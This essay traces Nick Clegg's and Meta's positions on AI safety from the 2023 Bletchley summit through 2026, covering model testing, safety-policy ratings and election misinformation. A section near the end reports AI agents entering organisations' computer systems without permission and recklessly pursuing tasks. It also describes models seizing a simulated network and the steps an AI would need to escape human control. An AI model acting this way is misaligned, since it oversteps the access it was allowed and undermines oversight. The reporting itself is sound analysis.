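On the second day, Meta joined an agreement on testing new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists it among the companies present, along with ten countries and the EU. The companies and governments recognised the importance of testing the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society, before and after deployment. Clifford said that the organisers had invited nine developers and all nine had signed. The text lists ten because it counts Google and Google DeepMind separately. China took no part, which Clifford attributed to the lack of security cooperation with Beijing and to Chinese and Western AI companies not serving each other's markets.

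Clegg had argued for regulating the uses of AI, but Meta now accepted that governments should examine the technology itself. The two positions are compatible because Clegg had objected to legislation, and the agreement was not law. Clifford conceded that in theory the companies could "walk away from it tomorrow", and the agreement does not let a government block a release.

The agreement was also vague. TIME reported that Sunak did not explain how it differed from a promise of early access that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had made in June, or whether governments would receive the models' parameters. Meta had not been part of the June promise, so the new agreement at least brought in more companies. Clifford told the MPs that testers should have a model in the form in which the public will get it, so a chatbot could be tested as a chatbot but an open model would need testing in full.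 That principle would have affected Meta more than most companies. Tests before release also matter most for an open model. The agreement shows what Meta endorsed in November 2023, but whether the company kept to it depends on what it did with later models.

### Meta's safety policy and its marks

Before the summit, the UK government asked leading AI companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas. The government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists these areas, including testing, the security of model parameters, research, misuse and the control of training data.

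In its answer, Meta (2023) relied heavily on its work on Llama 2. It said it had submitted the model to a hacking convention in Las Vegas, where more than 2,500 people attacked systems from several companies. It promised to guard the parameters of unreleased frontier models as closely as its most valuable trade secrets, and acknowledged that open release did not suit every model. It also described visible watermarks on pictures from its own image generator, which are directly relevant to Clegg's worry about fakes. Its entry on scaling up capabilities responsibly described past work but named no level of danger at which it would stop. Its whole entry on monitoring for misuse after release was "See response above", which referred readers to its channels for reporting faults.

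Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge and 14 other researchers marked six companies' answers against 42 practices the government had published the same day. They gave two points for a practice a company clearly met, one for a possible match and none for a failure. Meta came last with 48% and received the only F. Amazon scored 58%, OpenAI 74%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75% each, and Anthropic 82% (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best*). Meta did well on research into risks but lost most of its marks on securing model parameters and preventing misuse.

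Those are the areas where open release makes the recommended practices hard or impossible to follow, so the result partly reflects a decision Meta had made on principle. That decision probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If the 42 practices were spread evenly across the nine areas, those two would be worth about 19 of the 84 points, and Meta finished about 9 points behind Amazon and 29 behind Anthropic. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* also said that the practices were not policy that anyone had to enact.

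In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), Nate Soares and Matthew Gray each also ranked Meta last, and Gray described it as "fighting the brief at several points". Soares, the institute's president, wanted an indefinite halt to work on smarter-than-human AI and would have failed every company, so the order of the ranking is more informative than its severity. Both had seen the Cambridge-linked ranking before they published theirs. Two years later, a separate safety index again placed Meta in the lower group, Fortune (2025) reported.

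All these readers were judging documents in 2023, and a company's conduct can be better or worse than its documents suggest. Gray made this point about the exercise and wanted to see the companies' track records. Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, heard some of the companies present their policies at the roundtables and told reporters that it was "a bit like school kids marking their own homework", according to Computer Weekly. She did not single out Meta.

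A low mark for Meta's policy also doesn't mean Clegg's priorities were wrong. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself wrote after the summit that extreme risks "must not distract" from existing problems, including misinformation during elections (University of Cambridge's *The AI Summit was a promising start*). He concluded that voluntary self-regulation was not enough and that regulators needed the power to intervene at each stage of a model's development, as they can with new medicines.

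## What has happened since

Clegg's most urgent worry at Bletchley was that AI would disrupt the 2024 elections, but it affected them much less than he and many others had feared. He was already fairly relaxed by 9 April 2024, when he spoke at Meta's London offices. According to LBC's *AI can be ‘sword and shield’ against misinformation, Sir Nick Clegg says* (2024), he said it was right to be vigilant, but that AI was a "sword" as well as a "shield", because it was the main reason Meta was getting better at finding harmful posts.

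He gave a fuller account that September at Chatham House, the foreign affairs institute in London. According to the event transcript, *Can Democracy Survive the Pace of Technology?*, he said it was "striking how little effect AI has had at a systemic level", though he thought this could change overnight. He said that where AI did matter, it mostly sped up familiar problems, especially the making and spreading of misinformation.

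### Counting the fakes

In December, Clegg (2024) published Meta's figures in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections*. He reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated during the year's major elections, including those in the US, India, Indonesia, Britain and the EU. Meta also took down about 20 covert influence campaigns that year and found that generative AI had made such campaigns only slightly more productive.

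These are the company's own figures about its own platforms, and the 1% is a share of the fact-checkers' ratings. At Chatham House, Clegg had explained that automated systems predict which posts will spread widely and put them in a queue, from which the fact-checkers choose. A fake that nobody recognised as AI would not have been counted as one, and encrypted WhatsApp messages never entered the queue. Clegg had also argued that the important thing about a false post is how many people see it, which the 1% does not measure.

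Meta's image generator rejected 590,000 requests for pictures of Trump, Harris, Biden and the two vice-presidential candidates in the month before the US election. The number shows high demand for such images, but it doesn't separate jokes from smears, and people whose requests were rejected could try another company's tool.

Independent evidence supports the same conclusion. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton examined every case in WIRED's database of AI use in that year's elections around the world. They worked out what each person had used AI for and estimated what similar content would have cost without it. They found no intention to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. At Chatham House, Clegg had mentioned a use of this kind by Imran Khan, the former prime minister of Pakistan, who had campaigned from prison through an AI avatar.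 Most of the deceptive content would have been cheap to make without AI. The database could include only fakes that somebody had noticed, so it can't show how many there were. But Carrier Management (2024) reported that misinformation experts also thought AI content had so far failed to sway public opinion much, and that people had quickly debunked the best-known fakes, including one of Biden's voice.

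Disinformation was still a problem. Three days after Meta released its figures, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the country's presidential election. Intelligence documents had described a coordinated TikTok campaign to promote an outsider, Călin Georgescu, mainly through networks of accounts and paid influencers. Officials attributed little of the campaign to deepfakes.

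The alarm about AI and the 2024 elections, which Clegg had helped to raise, was somewhat exaggerated, as one would expect from his own argument about moral panics. Meta and dozens of other companies signed an accord against deceptive election content in February 2024, and such precautions may have helped, but we can't know what would have happened without them.

### Persuasion and watermarks

More generally, Clegg doubted that AI would change many votes because he thought people exaggerate the effect of any technology on political behaviour. He cited experiments that universities had run with Facebook during the 2020 American election. The researchers switched off the ranking of some volunteers' feeds and limited the reshared posts that others saw, and they found almost no effect on political attitudes. But the experiments took place before chatbots were widely used, and they did not test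 the effect of AI that argues with individual voters.

In later experiments, chatbots shifted voters' preferences between candidates. For *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for Harris or Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points.

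Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, some of them at the UK government's AI institute, ran a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to reduce accuracy.

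The participants in these studies had agreed to the conversations. Real voters may never start one, so the results don't show that chatbots have swung an election. They do make the evidence from 2024 less reassuring, because most of it came from counting public fakes. Fact-checkers can't see private conversations between voters and chatbots, and those conversations don't appear in Meta's queue.

Fakes have also become more convincing. A few days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a Facebook video imitated a bulletin from RTÉ, the national broadcaster, and showed the left-wing candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. Meta removed it, and Connolly won with about 63% of the vote, but the same video would have been a serious matter in a close contest.

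The shared watermarking Clegg had wanted from the industry achieved only part of what he hoped. In 2024 Meta began to label images that carried markers from other companies' generators as well as its own. But people could tamper with the watermarks, as Clegg admitted to reporters, according to Rappler, a Philippine news site. He later gave up on the broader idea, telling Thought Economics after his book came out in 2025 that marking all AI content was "not going to happen" because there would be too much of it. He proposed instead marking verified, authentic content and teaching people to distrust the rest. This is more practical, since honest publishers have a reason to cooperate and forgers don't, but it leaves the public to do much more of the checking.

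Meta also gave up part of the system behind Clegg's figures. In January 2025, days after he announced his departure, the company said it would end its professional fact-checking programme in the US and rely on notes written by users. It therefore can't produce a comparable US figure for later elections.

### Meta and the testing agreement

The testing agreement that Meta joined at Bletchley had its first real trial within six months. In the spring of 2024 the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, cited a Politico report that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all failed to give the UK institute access to their models before release, and that only Google DeepMind had done so. Llama 3, Meta's first major language model since the summit, came out on 18 April.

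A Meta spokesperson argued that Meta, as an American company, should have to comply only with American regulations. The concern behind this is reasonable, because a developer could spend months repeating tests if every country insisted on its own. During the summit, Clegg had called for consistent rules across the major jurisdictions. But the US and Britain had already agreed to cooperate on testing, and Meta could have raised the objection when it voluntarily joined the Bletchley agreement.

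The published text contained no specific duty to hand over a model, so it would be too strong to say that Meta broke a written promise. Readers of the newsletter disagreed about whether the companies had made any further commitments in private. The UK institute, known as AISI, gave a more positive account that year. It had tested one frontier model before deployment and described "real engagement from the leading companies", though it did not name them. Still, Sunak had announced that governments and companies would test new models together before release, and on the available evidence Meta did not do so with Llama 3.

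In late 2024 the British and American institutes published joint tests of models from two of Meta's rivals, covering a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December. They had tested both models before release. They published no such report on a Llama model that year, although in July Meta had released an open version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters that, in Meta's own tests, performed roughly as well as the best closed models. A year earlier, Clegg had called Meta's open models "quite stupid".

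Meta did make some cautious decisions. At the London event in April, its head of AI research, Joelle Pineau, said the company had decided not to release a speech generator openly because the potential for misuse was too great, according to City AM's *AI can’t be kept in the ‘clammy hands’ of Big Tech*. The decision was about the model itself, regardless of how people might eventually use it, and outsiders had to trust Meta to judge well.

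Clegg told the same audience that regulators were using a "rather crude rule of thumb" when they demanded more disclosure for models above a certain size. He said a small model tuned for a particular purpose might deserve more scrutiny than a large one. He was right, because size is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The obvious remedy is to test directly for dangerous abilities, which requires the kind of access the UK institute had been seeking.

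The institute has since gained influence, but its remit has narrowed. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Clegg had feared that talk of distant catastrophe would crowd out present problems. Some of those problems did receive less attention, although concern about national security and crime was as much the reason as concern about extinction. When Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from the public in April 2026, fearing that it could find and exploit flaws in networks worldwide, the institute was the only non-American government organisation to get access for testing. It released its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Anthropic still decided who got access, however, and Sunak told the paper that companies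 "can't be left to mark their own homework".

### The three reasons for calm

The Bletchley roundtable on loss of control said the systems of 2023 were relatively easy to control because they needed human prompting, planned badly and could do little in the real world. By the end of 2026, none of these reasons was very reassuring.

People still start most AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. But a single instruction can now start hours of work in which the agent chooses its next steps, corrects mistakes and passes parts of the job to other agents. The person who wrote the instruction may not see most of that work.

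Planning has improved even more. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that GPT-4 could succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person around five minutes. In late 2026 the leading models often finish tasks that would take a person a day or more.

In 2026, several leading developers acknowledged that their agents had got into real organisations' computer systems without permission. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described cases in which its models, during security tests, discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The company found no attempt at concealment in those cases.

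The clearest measurement comes from the UK institute. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, it reported that the two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done so. The test was in some ways easier than a real attack because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But the network was hardened and had no planted weaknesses, and both models did original security research to get in.

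Clegg still called language models "guessing machines" at Chatham House in 2024, and said the technology was "way more stupid and rudimentary than people think". The description has since become a poor guide to what these models can do.

None of this shows that AI will cause human extinction. In the institute's test, people told the models to attack. An agent that recklessly pursues an assigned task is dangerous, but it differs from one with a lasting aim of its own that people can't stop it from pursuing. After a successful break-in, an AI system would still have to take many more steps to escape human control permanently, such as keeping its computing power while governments and companies tried to shut it down. These results don't help much in estimating how likely those steps are.

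These developments affect the case for waiting, because Clegg's calm in 2023, like the roundtable's, was based on the limits of the models of the time, and those limits shrank within about three years. Anyone who still thinks the risk is remote now needs a different argument, for example that safeguards will keep pace or that physical limits will stop a runaway system.

Concern in government has also grown. In 2023 Sunak had told people not to lose sleep over a loss of control. Lynch (2026) reported in *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction* that in December 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, suggested he was worried about possible human extinction. Days earlier the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had told MPs of a warning that AI could advance beyond human control. Ministers' worries don't measure how likely these outcomes are, but they show that concern has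 spread well beyond the AI laboratories and their critics.

### Clegg after Meta

At the Chatham House event, Clegg also recalled what he had told the summit's hosts, which the summit records do not include. He said he had asked Sunak and Dowden whether an imaginary "Mrs Miggins" of 56 Orchard Close was keener on AI or more terrified of it after two days of coverage about its terrors. He accepted that safety work was important, but thought political leaders should also explain what AI could do for medicine, education and public services. He was speaking from memory ten months later, but his account fits what he had said in public at the time and suggests that he made the same case to ministers directly.

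Clegg left Meta at the start of 2025. That autumn, he told an audience that Silicon Valley had decided after Trump's election to "join themselves at the hip" with the new administration, and that he "wouldn't have been very helpful" in that atmosphere (New Statesman, 2025). His book *How to Save the Internet* came out in September. *Former Meta exec Nick Clegg* (Albergotti, 2025) describes it as generous to Zuckerberg but critical of the belief that America can dominate AI alone. Clegg wanted the US to work with its allies on shared infrastructure and the free flow of data. In the Thought Economics interview, he said the US, India and Europe should agree on basic guardrails, including for the training and transparency of AI models.

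Clegg's view of existential risk has hardly changed. He repeated the comparison with bicycles, radio and video games in the same interview, and added television advertising for Crispy Pancakes. In October 2025 he pushed back on the idea of superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, and called AI companies' valuations "unbelievable, crazy", according to Newsio's *Chance of AI market correction is ‘pretty high’* (2025). By then Zuckerberg had set up a laboratory at Meta with "superintelligence" in its name. Clegg may have had an interest in playing down the risk while he worked there, but he kept to his view after he left, which is some evidence that he meant it.

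Clegg kept to his position as the industry's warnings grew louder. Martindale (2026) reported in *AI leaders clash over safety fears* that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among those calling for a slowdown in September 2026, while Trump and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia dismissed their fears. The following month, Clegg called such warnings "apocalyptic hyperbole" and said it was "just nonsense" that AI would become a Terminator-type robot that would "zap us all" (Lester, 2026, *AI warnings by tech leaders are 'apocalyptic hyperbole', says Sir Nick Clegg*). That is the easiest version of the fear to ridicule, but the loss of control that people discussed at Bletchley doesn't require a robot, and the incidents of 2026 involved only software.

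His view of outside oversight has changed much more. In 2023 he defended Llama 2 by pointing to Meta's own testing, and wanted governments to regulate uses of AI and leave the technology largely alone. At a conference in Amsterdam in September 2026, he said the idea that laboratories could go on "marking your own homework" for another 10 or 20 years "ain't going to happen". He called for baseline standards of transparency, testing and accountability for every company (Constantin, 2026, *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework*).

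The reason he gave was political. He described an "almost pitchfork rebellion" against AI in the US, where developers had cancelled many data centre projects, and expected it to get worse without common standards. He was also concerned that such an expensive technology concentrates power in a few hands. His case for oversight therefore doesn't depend on any forecast of catastrophe, which makes it useful to governments whose members disagree about the risk. He now has a different commercial interest, as a partner in the investment firm Hiro Capital, and still thinks the EU's AI Act puts European companies at a disadvantage.

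Clegg added that his standards did not necessarily mean pre-release testing, although that kind of testing matters most for the open models he had spent years defending.
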